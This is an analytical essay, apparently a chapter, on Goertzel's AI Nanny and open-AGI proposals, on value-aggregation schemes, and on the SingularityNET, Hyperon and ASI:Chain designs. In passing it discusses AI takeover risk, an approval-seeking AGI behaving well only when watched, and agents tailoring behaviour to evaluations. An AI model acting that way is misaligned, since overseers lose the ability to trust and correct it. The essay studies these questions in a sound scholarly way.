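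Robin Hanson, another economist, has a less dramatic worry about world government. He argues that large organizations, like old software, tend to become rigid and decay, and that younger competitors usually replace them. A world government would have no competitors. Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. Under a Nanny, a researcher with an unpopular theory of Friendly AI might have nowhere else to go, and no other country would be trying a different approach that could expose the Nanny's mistakes. Delaying the Singularity would be worth little if research on how to make it a good one stagnated.

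Nick Bostrom is more willing to accept this trade-off. His paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings, and human officers would respond if someone seemed to be making a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom acknowledges that a tyrant could use such a system, and he does not recommend building it now. But he thinks surveillance on this scale might be necessary for survival if technology ever allowed a few individuals to destroy civilization. Because people would run the panopticon, a later government could in principle dismantle it. The Nanny would be harder to get rid of, so Caplan's objection is more serious for Goertzel than for Bostrom.

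### Goertzel's later view

Goertzel does not appear to have withdrawn the proposal, but he never fully committed to it. He called the 2011 article a "call to brains" instead of a call to arms, and wrote that the idea irritated him. In the first of his 2026 posts on avoiding catastrophe, he discusses the dangers of AGI at length without mentioning the Nanny. He presents global surveillance as a fascist extreme and warns that closed development could produce an "uninspectable sovereign", a ruler that nobody can check and that itself becomes the main danger. A Nanny built in secret by one party would fit this description, though one with published code and international inspectors would fit it less well, at least at first.

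He was more explicit in his 2026 debate with Shapira, where he called a benevolent, democratic world government setting the pace of AGI "a pleasant idea to science fictionally speculate about". He said geopolitics was not moving that way and he did not see how it would in the next few years. In 2011 he had relied on growing international unity to make the cooperative route possible, so by his own account that route is closed for now. He now worries about Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each controlling an early AGI for geopolitical ends. Any of them would be a plausible candidate to install a Nanny by force, but that route would begin with the outcome he fears.

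He has also come to doubt the kind of machine he once proposed, which was supposed to keep its goals and avoid rapid growth for up to two centuries. He told Shapira that permanently fixing the 2026 values of one part of society in a very powerful system could fail in bizarre ways and was not really feasible. He expected that if developers tried to restrict an AI, someone would connect it to something else and the combination would grow.

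He also now expects human-level AI by about 2029, which leaves little time for a project he once thought would take a couple of decades. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up or slow down everyone's AI research, he chose to speed it up, because he thinks his own group can reach AGI first.

Goertzel told Shapira that the most dangerous period would fall between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence. The Nanny would have extended that period to as much as 200 years under a single guardian. He now prefers a shorter transition with power spread across a network, although a few large holders of the network's tokens might gain control of it, since these tradable units often carry votes. In 2011 he asked his critics for a less odious alternative to the Nanny, and he seems to believe he has found one.

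## What "open" and "decentralized" mean, and the 2012 case for open AGI

The alternative Goertzel believes he has found is AGI that is open and decentralized. People use these two words for at least five properties, and a system can have some of them without the others:

1. The developers publish the code, so anyone can read and copy the program.
2. They publish the weights, the trained numbers that make a neural network work, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model.
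3. They work in the open, so outsiders can follow the project and contribute to it.
4. The system runs on many machines in different places.
5. Many parties share control, so none of them can change, direct or shut down the system alone.

| System | Code | Weights | Open process | Many machines | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, a free operating system | Yes | None to publish | Yes | No, each copy runs by itself | Partly |
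| Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024 | Partly | Yes | No | No, each copy runs by itself | Only over copies |
| Bitcoin, a digital currency | Yes | None to publish | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Gemini, in Google's own data centers | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Control is the hardest of the five to judge. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, still has the final say over the official version, but anyone who disagrees with him can fork it. Meta's staff alone decided how to train Llama 3, but Meta can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. According to Peterson, Miller and Duettmann in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Bitcoin could misbehave only if a supermajority of participants did something visibly illegitimate. In 2014, however, GHash.io, a group of users who pooled their machines, briefly had about half of the network's computing power. Spreading its data centers across several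 continents doesn't weaken Google's control over them.

SingularityNET says its platform has published code and an open development process, runs on many machines, and is under shared control. Developers who sell AI services through it may keep their model weights private. In 2012 Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt could claim only published code and an open development process for OpenCog, whose core ran as a single application. They mentioned Bitcoin as a model for a distributed version, but they mainly defended open development.

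### Improving the odds

Goertzel and Pitt start from the view that nobody can guarantee a Friendly AGI. Their position falls between those of two other researchers. Hugo de Garis thought a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about human benefit, just as people rarely change their diet because they wonder what animals feel. Mark Waser thought greater intelligence leads to greater cooperation, which would make Friendly AI nearly inevitable. Safety methods wouldn't help much if de Garis is right and wouldn't be necessary if Waser is, so Goertzel and Pitt's argument requires the outcome to depend at least partly on what developers do.

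That is plausible, since nobody has established either extreme, but it leaves open how much developers can achieve. Goertzel and Pitt want AGI to be "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly, yet they admit that it seems impossible to estimate how much their methods would help. The methods might raise the chance from 50 percent to 90, or from 10 percent to 12. At 12 percent, humanity would still probably be doomed, and stopping AGI development would look much better than trying to improve the odds.

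Goertzel and Pitt call their preference for openness an intuition and do not try to prove it. It comes partly from their distrust of self-appointed elites and partly from their expectation that outsiders will find flaws. Programmers know the second idea as Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They add that secrecy shuts out both theorists who could find mistakes in a design and programmers who could find them in the code.

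Linus's law is only a tendency. The month after their paper appeared, the makers of OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts much of the web's traffic, released a version with a serious flaw. Anyone could read the code, but researchers took two years to report the flaw, now known as Heartbleed. The law also works much better for code than for weights. A programmer can read a line of code and see what it does, but nobody can find a dangerous goal by reading billions of trained numbers. OpenCog would have gained more from public scrutiny than today's leading models would, because its goals were explicit.

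Goertzel and Pitt concede that terrorists could fork an open project and make something terrible, and that nobody can rigorously weigh this risk against the others. The Singularity Institute, which had helped found OpenCog, by then preferred closed development. A closed group's work may still leak, but if the leak comes five years later, everyone else has had that time to prepare.

### The nine methods

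Two of the nine methods concern ethical understanding. Goertzel and Pitt argue that people use several kinds of memory to judge right and wrong, and that an AGI should have them all. It should compare a situation with similar ones from its past, sense what others feel, reason from principles, form good habits, notice when an ethical question comes up, and keep track of its own goals. People would then teach it in stages, as they teach children, because it would need to learn simple things like sharing before it could understand much about justice. The AGI would also need to see its teachers follow the rules they taught. In the plan for OpenCog, human players would teach game characters in a shared virtual world, and the characters would start out biased toward seeking their teacher's approval.

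Such a machine would still need a reason to act on what it understood. If it seeks approval, it may learn to behave well only when somebody is watching.

Goertzel and Pitt propose giving an AGI a few stable top goals, from which it would derive its own subgoals. They deliberately depart from human psychology because people drop their goals, misjudge what they are pursuing, and often abuse power when nobody oversees them. Each top goal would belong to a network of related concepts, which would preserve much of its meaning if the AGI lost the goal itself. The OpenCog characters of 2012 were far from this design. Their goals included keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and Goertzel and Pitt admit that they had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness.

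They also want the early stages of recursive self-improvement to go slowly, with people and other AGIs involved in the changes. They note that this is almost the opposite of sealing an AGI in an isolated computer. Their approach requires an AGI with a strong built-in motivation to consult others, even though doing so slows it down. Open code makes this hard to enforce, since anyone could fork the project and remove that motivation.

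Two more methods draw the AGI's values from many people. Goertzel and Pitt want to connect the AGI closely to the "Global Brain", the combined system of people, computers and networks. The AGI could learn from the players of online games, and developers could use websites to gather a consensus on human values. New Zealand's police tried something similar in 2007, when they invited the public to help draft a new policing law on a wiki. But Goertzel and Pitt thought the internet of their day was badly suited to this, because people mostly exchanged very short messages with others who agreed with them. They preferred long, moderated discussions between opponents, modeled on a method that helped South Africa end apartheid peacefully. In that method, people with opposing views worked out possible futures together in detail.

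The remaining methods are to create a community of AGIs that correct one another, to advance AGI software and ethical theory together, and to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later". Goertzel and Pitt concede that the community would not protect against a member that underwent a hard takeoff.

### Blended and extrapolated values

Goertzel had earlier tried to define collective values more formally. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010), he proposed searching for a set of goals and beliefs, *g*, that does well on four measures: logical consistency (*L*), compactness (*C*), evidence for its beliefs (*E*), and average similarity to the sets that people actually hold (*S*). One version would choose the *g* with the highest value of

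*w*1 · *L*(*g*) + *w*2 · *C*(*g*) + *w*3 · *E*(*g*) + *w*4 · *S*(*g*),

where each *w* is the importance of one measure. Goertzel left open whether to add the measures up like this, and also what kind of average to use for similarity.

How much minorities' views count could depend on the kind of average used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one set of values scores a perfect 1 with 90 people out of 100 but only 0.1 with the other ten, while a compromise scores 0.8 with everybody. Under the ordinary average, the majority's set wins by 0.91 to 0.8. Under the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence, the compromise wins by 0.8 to about 0.53. Goertzel called such free choices "a feature not a bug", and expected people to argue about them.

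By 2012 he and Pitt preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition, because readers had mistaken the earlier idea for a simple average. A blend combines the most essential parts of different views into something new, and the people involved must agree that it includes enough of their own views. They would create the blend themselves through discussion.

Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition would have an AI do this work. The AI would calculate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would ask for it if they knew there was no orange juice. Where people's extrapolated wishes differ, as they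 might about pizza toppings, the AI should not interfere.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to murder Steve, but his extrapolated volition does not include that wish. In Goertzel's version, Fred wants to marry Susie because she unconsciously reminds him of his mother. A wiser Fred would be disgusted, so the same reasoning implies that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel thought most people would be extremely wary of a machine that told them such things, and that an AI that made the discovery for Fred would take away part of what makes him human. This is a good objection to a machine that overrules people's private choices. But a wiser Fred, and a wiser humanity, might also want people to be free to make their own mistakes, in which case a machine that followed their extrapolated volition would let Fred marry Susie.

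Goertzel also doubted that extrapolation would lead to one answer. In experiments with a reasoning program, he found that repairing inconsistent beliefs one at a time sometimes produced beliefs very different from the original ones, even when a consistent set existed that was much closer to them. He acknowledged that this was not quite the same as extrapolating a person's values.

Blending has a different weakness, which is that it can build in the moral errors of its time. The Arbital article asks how the ancient Greeks could have programmed a superintelligence without ruining the future by later standards. A blend of the views of free Greeks would almost certainly have included slavery, whereas extrapolation at least tries to anticipate moral progress. Goertzel answers that the AI's values would evolve along with humanity. That works only if a powerful AGI doesn't hold back the people who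 would change the old values.

If everyone must accept the blend, a small group can also refuse until it gets what it wants. In a 2023 note in the Arbital article, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting an extreme version of this problem in a related voting scheme. Suppose that a random person will rule the world if negotiations fail, and that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1 to the other 99 percent and hell is worth −100, failed negotiations are worth an average of 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 to them. They would be better off accepting a deal that gave them nothing, so the 1 percent could demand nearly everything. Goertzel and Pitt do not specify what happens if people can't agree on a blend.

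Neither method is ready for use. Yudkowsky considered his 2004 paper obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and the Arbital article recommends that anyone's first attempt be a more limited, task-based AI. Blending could at least begin with existing tools.

Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, developed the 2012 paper's approach by treating ethics as negotiation. He recalls a Harvard class in which the philosopher Michael Sandel asked whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to save four who each needed a new organ. One student suggested using the organs of one of the four, who would die anyway, to save the other three. This spoiled the dilemma, but Cox thinks an AGI should learn to look for extra options in this way. He would also replace the golden rule with a "rainbow rule" of treating others as *they* would like you to treat them. Negotiation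 protects people only while the other side needs their consent or cares about it, and Cox admits that an AGI might demand total surrender, as ancient Athens did when it negotiated with the weak island of Melos.

### How much depends on openness

Little of this requires open source, despite the paper's title. A closed company could build in ethical understanding, set stable goals and slow down self-improvement, and it could more easily keep anyone from undoing that work. It could also run a community of AGIs by itself and consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a language model.

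Openness mainly lets outsiders check a developer's claims about its AGI. If a company said that its AGI followed values that millions of people had agreed on, the public would otherwise have to trust the company. Published code and explicit goals would let people check, though they would still need to confirm that the AGI was running the published version. A community of AGIs would also be harder for one owner to corrupt if different people owned its members, but that depends on shared control, which published code alone does not provide.

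### "Sooner not later"

Goertzel and Pitt wanted serious work on AGI to start early because early progress would be slow. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas would take longer to develop in 2012 than ten years later. They thought practical work was then in no danger of outpacing ethical theory. If serious work began only when powerful hardware was plentiful, people who cared little about ethics could rush ahead by brute force.

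Goertzel and Pitt were largely right about the hardware. Later in 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest after training on two graphics cards made for video games, and companies began to put large amounts of money and computing power into neural networks. OpenAI started in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. By 2026 the leading systems came from well-funded companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenCog had not led to AGI. Goertzel and Pitt were less right about who would rush to build AGI, because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic joined the race despite worrying about AI risk more than most people did.

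Their advice is harder to judge than their forecast, because too few people followed it to test it. The advice assumes developers could have built AGI on slow hardware. If the necessary methods work only with enormous computing power, more effort in 2012 would have produced no early AGI to learn from. An early success might also have ended the slow period by showing investors what was possible.

In an online discussion of the paper, *[link] Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, one reader called this part "a little shaky" and noted that Goertzel would benefit if people followed the advice. The reader who shared the paper doubted that its approach would work with a hard takeoff or a serious hardware overhang, meaning a stock of computing power that a new AGI could use at once. Such a stock now exists, so the slow period that the 2012 advice relied on is over. If Hyperon succeeded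 tomorrow, its owners or anyone who forked it could look for space in the giant data centers that companies have built for other models.

### Safety without a central solution

Peterson and colleagues make a separate case for decentralization. They regard civilization as already a superintelligence, because people, companies and machines together can solve far more problems than any individual. Civilization has no single goal, but on the whole it serves human interests, because most of its work consists of voluntary exchanges that people enter only when they expect to benefit. They want many AGIs with different owners and purposes to join this system, so that no single AGI replaces it. They argue that if designers can control the first AGI well enough to give it good goals, they can also stop it from taking over and spread its abilities widely instead. Their model is the US Constitution,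 whose framers divided power mainly to avoid tyranny.

Preventing a takeover may well be easier than specifying everything that people value. But the designers would also have to pass up the chance to rule the world, and voluntary exchange benefits people only while they have something to offer. Peterson and colleagues expect AGI to make human skills almost worthless, so they propose giving every living person a one-time, equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, mostly in a trust that would pay out gradually. This would help only if the AGIs, or whoever controlled them, respected people's property.

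The plan also depends on computers that an AGI can't break into. Peterson and colleagues think researchers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that even a 3 percent loss in performance makes wide adoption unlikely. They are more hopeful about blockchains, because thieves attack them constantly and insecure ones don't survive. But they estimate that the performance loss on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, is at least ten thousand times that of a secure chip whose loss they already consider too high. An AGI could hardly do all its thinking on a machine that slow.

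The community behind a decentralized system can also override its programs, as Ethereum's did in 2016. Hackers had exploited a bug to take $60 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. The community responded with a new version of Ethereum in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent, since nobody was supposed to be able to override the programs. For an AGI, though, such an override might be the only way to correct a disastrous mistake.

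Peterson and colleagues propose something rather like a Nanny to guard against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. A network of automatic monitors would watch for weapons and for faults in one another. It would reveal nothing to humans unless it detected warning signs that everyone had agreed on beforehand, but it would have "an effective monopoly of force" and act immediately against violations. They have no simple answer to the danger that one country would finish such a system first and attack the others.

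### Bostrom on openness and the race

Nick Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AGI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017), he weighs this advantage against the effect of openness on the race to build AGI. Developers who all have the same algorithms are more closely matched, so one that pauses for safety work may lose its lead. If a safety mechanism takes six months to finish after the rest of the AI is ready, a developer with a year's lead can wait for it and stay ahead, but one with a week's lead can't.

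A larger group of developers is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are careful is about 73 percent with three developers and about 12 percent with twenty.

Open code may not spread power widely either. If algorithms are free, whoever owns the most computing power has the advantage, which tends to favour people and governments that are already rich. Bostrom sees an exception if the last missing piece is a new idea, since a small group could add it to the published work of others and win. He also warns that AGIs built from the same code may share the same flaw. This is a serious problem for Goertzel and Pitt, who expect a community of AGIs to correct any member that goes wrong.

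Bostrom does think openness could benefit safety. Developers get plenty of feedback about how capable their AI is but can easily fool themselves about how safe it is, so outsiders may help more with safety than with performance. He therefore treats openness as several separate choices, each a matter of degree. At the extreme, a laboratory could install webcams to let outsiders listen in on its meetings. He thinks sharing safety techniques is almost always good, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. He worries more about publishing code and scientific results, especially in the last stages before superintelligence.

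A developer could therefore publish its work early and stop later. But as Bostrom points out, nobody can rely on a promise to share if the developer is free to withdraw it. When OpenAI was new, Goertzel noted on his website that it was starting with open-source development but had made no long-term commitment to it. By 2020, OpenAI offered its leading model to the public only through its own servers. Goertzel now wants to make openness irreversible by running AGI on a network that no single party can close. If Bostrom is right about the race, such a network would also be very hard to pause.

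## How SingularityNET, Hyperon and ASI:Chain work, and what has been built

Goertzel wants to run AGI on a network with three parts. SingularityNET is a marketplace where AI programs sell services to people and to one another. Hyperon is the AI system he hopes will become AGI. ASI:Chain is the blockchain that would let Hyperon run on machines with many different owners.

A blockchain is a record that many computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies. The nodes check each new batch of transactions and add it only if enough of them agree. Each batch contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to redo every later batch and get the other nodes to accept the result. A smart contract is a program that lives on a blockchain. The nodes all run it and must get the same result, so neither party to a deal can stop it from taking effect. The Innovator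 (2017) explained that AI agents on SingularityNET use these contracts to exchange work, agree on its value and pay each other automatically.

### One request through the marketplace

Suppose an agent that answers legal questions receives a contract in French and needs a translator. With invented prices, the deal would go like this:

1. *Offer.* The translator's owner lists it in the registry, a smart contract that SingularityNET publishes for this purpose. The translation program stays on the owner's own computer.
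2. *Search.* The legal agent looks through the registry by organization, service name or tag, and finds the translator under "translation".
3. *Deposit.* The legal agent puts 10 tokens into an escrow contract, which holds money for buyers and sellers. It then opens a payment channel to the translator, with an expiry date.
4. *Work.* With each page, the legal agent signs a note that raises the total the translator may collect. At 0.1 tokens a page, the note reaches 3 tokens after 30 pages. A small program called a daemon sits beside the translator, checks the payment and passes the page on.
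5. *Payment.* The translator's owner presents the latest note to the escrow contract and receives 3 tokens. If the owner never claims them, the legal agent can take its money back once the channel expires.

The notes pass directly between the two agents, so 30 payments need only about three transactions on the blockchain. According to the documentation for SingularityNET's *snet-daemon* (2019), the daemon handles everything to do with the blockchain. The translator's developer therefore doesn't have to rewrite the program for it.

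None of these steps checks the translation. The escrow contract can verify that the buyer signed for 3 tokens, but not that the translation is any good. A cheated buyer loses only the price of about a page before it stops paying, which is tolerable for translations but not for medical advice.

Reputation is supposed to fill this gap, but it was still a plan in the project's main design document, *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023). The paper quotes SingularityNET's product chief, Jan Horlings, on AI-DSL, a tool then in development. It would identify what each service does, check a reputation score with several components, and assemble the fastest, cheapest or best combination for a job.

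A trustworthy score is hard to produce. The translator's owner could set up a thousand fake buyers, have them hire the translator and leave glowing reviews, and get most of the money back. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue in *AgentReputation* that existing reputation systems fail in decentralized markets for AI agents, partly because agents can tailor their behaviour to the evaluation and partly because skill at one task does not reliably carry over to another. For example, a translator with a perfect record on restaurant menus might still translate a contract badly.

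### From a market to a mind

The marketplace had a social aim from the start. SingularityNET (2019) stated in its white paper that the benefits of AI should not go only to a small set of powerful institutions. The founders also hoped that AIs on the platform would learn from each other and collaborate. According to Bitcoin Magazine, they thought this could be one of the biggest breakthroughs in the history of AI.

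The reasoning behind that hope is roughly that agents can hire other agents, so the market can split up a job that no single agent could do. Combinations that work well would attract more customers, and developers would add new agents wherever they saw unmet demand. The network would handle a widening range of tasks, until its abilities were general even though each agent's were narrow. A human economy already works somewhat like this, producing more than a billion smartphones a year although no single person knows how to make one from raw materials.

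But an economy consists of people, each of whom already has general intelligence. When a supplier fails or a specification makes no sense, somebody notices and works out what to do. A market of narrow agents has nobody who can do this. It also lacks a good way to assign credit. If a job passes through five agents and the result is excellent, the escrow contract pays all five but does not record which of them made it excellent. And customers pay for what they need now, so developers have little reason to fund years of learning that might make an agent more general.

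Services on the market also lack a shared understanding of the task. Alexey Potapov, one of Hyperon's main developers, gives the example of a language model that plays chess by calling a specialist chess program, and is asked to play on two boards at once, moving the same type of piece on both at every turn. The language model lacks the positions and the chess program lacks the extra rule, so neither has enough information to choose the moves. Potapov was criticizing language models with plug-ins, and his example is less convincing now that they can keep notes and check the board between moves. It applies better to SingularityNET's marketplace, where a service can return an answer without sharing any of the information behind it.

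Hyperon is the intended solution. Horlings expected it to be a very general service among many narrow ones, and under the roadmap, the narrow services would gradually become plug-ins for it. Most of the generality would then come from Hyperon, and the market would supply it with specialized services and customers.

### Hyperon's parts

All of Hyperon's components share one store of knowledge, the Atomspace. It is a kind of graph, a set of points joined by links. In an ordinary graph, a link joins two points, as in "Anna likes chess". In the Atomspace, a link can join any number of points or other links, so the system can record that Boris doubts the statement "Anna likes chess". Each point or link is called an Atom and can carry numbers for how probable or important it is.

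Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, works by matching patterns in this store. Suppose the Atomspace contains (Rex is a dog), (Milo is a dog) and (Tama is a cat). A MeTTa program can search for the pattern ($x is a dog), where $x is a variable, and return (walk $x) for each match, which gives (walk Rex) and (walk Milo).

Unusually, MeTTa programs are themselves Atoms. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) explains that the programs sit in the Atomspace and act on it. Hyperon can therefore search its own rules, reason about them and rewrite them, just as it does with facts. Potapov argues that Hyperon could not inspect its rules this way if they were written in a general-purpose language such as Python. Goertzel had once concluded that serious AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because they could end up spending 30 years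 of their careers on it. He made an exception for MeTTa because his team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed.

The components would divide up a problem between them. Suppose biologists want to know why some fruit flies live unusually long.

| Component | What it does | Its part in the fly problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) | Draws uncertain conclusions from evidence | Estimates how likely it is that a certain gene slows ageing |
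| MOSES | Breeds small programs by varying them, testing them and keeping the best | Finds a short rule that predicts long life from the activity of several genes |
| Economic Attention Allocation (ECAN) | Spreads importance between connected Atoms, rather like money | Steers computing power toward genes that new results have made interesting |
| Pattern mining | Finds combinations that keep recurring | Picks out two genes that are often active together |
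| Neural networks, including language models | Process text, images and other raw data | Turn research papers into Atoms |

Goertzel and his colleagues call the cooperation they hope for "cognitive synergy". When one method gets stuck, another can work on the problem in a different form. If PLN has too many genes to consider, ECAN can narrow them down, and a rule that MOSES has evolved becomes another Atom for PLN to reason about. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) extends this idea to language models, which MeTTa programs could query much as they query the Atomspace, and which PLN might help retrain.

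Synergy is a reasonable idea, but so far it is mostly a design principle. The components could also spread one another's errors. If a language model misreads a paper, PLN may draw a false conclusion, and ECAN may then direct more computing power to the wrong gene.

The design also complicates Goertzel's old claim that such a system would work from explicit goals. Hyperon would pursue goals that programmers can read, but some of its activity would be spontaneous and could produce new goals, much as he suspected in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser. Reading Hyperon's list of goals would therefore explain only part of its behavior.

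### One inference in PLN

PLN can estimate how many miners have a chronic cough from the statements "most miners smoke" and "some smokers have a chronic cough", whereas traditional logic can conclude nothing about that number from them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of miners smoke and 30 percent of smokers have a chronic cough, while in the adult population 20 percent smoke and 10 percent have the cough.

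The system first works out the figure for non-smokers. Out of 100 adults, 20 smoke, and 6 of those cough. Since 10 adults cough altogether, the other 4 must be among the 80 non-smokers, which is 5 percent. PLN's deduction rule then combines the two groups:

P(cough | miner) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

So PLN infers that about 25 percent of miners have a chronic cough. It also assigns this conclusion a confidence value based on the amount of evidence for it.

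The calculation assumes that, among smokers and among non-smokers, miners are no more likely to cough than anyone else. Coal dust makes that false, so 25 percent is probably too low. PLN can correct the estimate when better evidence arrives. If it gives its conclusion the weight of 20 observations, and a survey then finds that 50 out of 100 miners cough, the revised figure is (5 + 50) / 120, or about 46 percent. PLN also doesn't require all of the system's beliefs to be consistent. It can build a consistent set of beliefs about one subject when it needs to and leave contradictions elsewhere.

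A computer can easily carry out a single step like this, but choosing which step to take is hard. If the system has 100 possible inferences at each stage, there are 10 billion possible chains of five. Goertzel calls this problem inference control and says it is the hardest part of making logic-based AI work at scale. He thinks no fixed rule or formula can solve it, so the system should do a lot of slow, clumsy reasoning, learn which steps helped, and use those lessons to reason better the next time.

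That is plausible, since game-playing programs have learned to search well by a similar process. But much everyday reasoning lacks the clear measure of success that winning a game provides. Goertzel writes that his field has known for decades that a system would have to learn inference control, and that the field lacked only the infrastructure to experiment at scale. By his account, then, the central problem of his approach is still at the experimental stage.

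### MeTTa on the blockchain

MeTTa is also the language for smart contracts on ASI:Chain. In principle, one program could contain both a reasoning step and the rules for who may run it and who pays. In 2023 the plan was to use MeTTa this way on another blockchain, HyperCycle, but in his 2026 posts Goertzel gives that role to ASI:Chain.

Greg Meredith, who leads the work on running MeTTa across a network, describes the process in the 2023 paper. A person or an agent signs a MeTTa program and submits it to a node. The signature identifies a digital wallet, which must hold enough tokens to pay for the computing and storage. The node translates the program into Rholang, a language Meredith designed for running tasks at the same time, and runs it. The other nodes verify a log of the run. The fee also protects the network, because an attacker flooding it with useless programs would have to pay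 for each one.

Meredith gives a speed of about 1,000 transactions per second for each processor in a node, and expects capacity to grow as nodes join. He counts each lasting transfer of data as a transaction, so the figure isn't comparable with payments on a credit card network. But if every node has to check all the work of every other node, adding nodes makes the network more reliable and adds little capacity. Capacity grows only if the network divides into groups that check their own work, and a smaller group is easier to corrupt.

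Asianet Newsable's *Goodbye Cloud, Hello ASI Chain*, a promotional piece, says that the blockchain aims to keep working even if half its nodes "go rogue". That is above the limit computer scientists proved in the 1980s for networks where messages can be delayed unpredictably, which can reach reliable agreement only if fewer than a third of their nodes are faulty or malicious. The article is more convincing on cost, noting that a program that planned its actions through 10,000 steps of reasoning would incur enormous fees on Ethereum.

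In his 2026 proposal for making the network hard to copy, Goertzel suggests running most of the logic and statistics on ordinary servers, because doing it all under strong encryption would be expensive. Only a thin layer that selects the most important next steps would run on the ASI:Chain blockchain.

### What exists in 2026

Hyperon exists as software, but its developers have not finished the network for it. In 2023 they expected the tools to move from alpha to full production versions by 2025. In the first of his 2026 posts on avoiding catastrophe, Goertzel reported that his team now had a scalable infrastructure for running all of Hyperon's kinds of AI on networks of powerful machines. But in the second post, about a week later, he wrote that ASI:Chain was still rolling out, and that the team was debugging it, scaling it up and integrating it with the tools that spread the Atomspace across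 many computers.

The most visible application is a set of AI agents called OmegaClaw, whose code is public. Goertzel says that the agents use PLN to help them reason and have shown a "remarkable ability" to revise their own code and architecture. He also reports that Rejuve.Bio, a longevity venture connected with SingularityNET, uses PLN to interpret biological data. These are his own descriptions. A convincing test would have outsiders score OmegaClaw on the same tasks with and without PLN.

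Hyperon and OmegaClaw appear to have no public scores on any of the benchmarks that the leading laboratories use to compare their models. A project can be valuable long before it does well on such tests, so this doesn't prove the system is weak. But Goertzel wrote in a 2026 post that his team was not far from systems that would outperform the big companies' language models "in key practical ways", though he also called his approach "in many ways less mature" than theirs. Outsiders have no results by which to judge his prediction.

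There is also little evidence that people use the marketplace. According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, developers last updated the daemon's code on 1 March 2026, so somebody still maintains it, and 52 people had starred (bookmarked) the project. Better evidence would be how many customers pay for services, how much they spend, and how often one agent hires another without a person arranging it, but SingularityNET does not seem to publish these figures in a form that outsiders can check.

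Money has been a constraint throughout. SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling tokens in December 2017, far less than the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged two years earlier. When Goertzel was designing his early encrypted networks, he briefly considered a digital currency, but he thought it would take too long to become fast enough to compete with Mastercard and Visa. He has joked that if he had foreseen how eagerly people would speculate in such a currency, he would have invented Bitcoin and Hyperon would be "a far better funded project". Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing* reports that Fetch.ai, another member of the ASI Alliance, allocates $10 million a year to projects that build AI agents with its tools, but this money is not set aside for Hyperon.

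Goertzel argues that Hyperon can be built despite the lack of money because it won't need giant data centers. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which sends corrections through the whole network, so the processors have to exchange data very quickly. Hyperon would favour methods such as predictive coding, in which each part of a network adjusts mainly in response to nearby signals. Ordinary computers in different places could then share the work.

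This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has shown that such methods can match the best language models at a comparable scale. Hyperon's design also uses language models in several components. As long as those models come from giant data centers, Hyperon depends indirectly on the infrastructure it is supposed to replace.

### Goertzel's forecasts

For at least twenty years, Goertzel has expected AGI fairly soon. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", and in 2014 he published a book with almost the same title. In 2024 he thought human-level AGI could plausibly arrive in three to eight years. In his 2026 debate with Shapira, he gave 2029 as his date.

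| Year | Forecast or plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A Singularity in ten years, if people really tried | No AGI by 2016 |
| 2014 | The same, again in ten years | No agreed AGI by 2024 |
| 2019 | Work that year to give OpenCog and the robot Sophia a genuine model of other people's minds | Around 2020, developers began to consider rebuilding OpenCog almost from scratch |
| 2023 | Full production versions of the network's tools by 2025 | The team was still debugging them in 2026 |
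| 2024 | Human-level AGI in three to eight years | Open until 2032 |
| 2026 | Human-level AGI in about 2029 | Open |

The first two forecasts depended on a serious effort, so Goertzel can fairly say that nobody met the condition. But that condition also makes the forecasts nearly impossible to refute, because any failure to produce AGI can be blamed on too little effort. Huge sums have since gone into AI, though mostly into the neural networks that he thinks are insufficient.

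His account of his earlier systems has a similar pattern. The programs he wrote in the early 1990s led to no practical applications, and he wondered whether they were too small or the approach was fundamentally flawed. Webmind, his internet-based system of the late 1990s, ran into the limits of the infrastructure of the time. OpenCog later proved too slow and too hard to use. Each time he had good technical reasons for building a new system, but it is still unclear whether the approach is fundamentally flawed. Hyperon should be a better test, because if it fails, he can't as easily blame the lack of a scalable platform.

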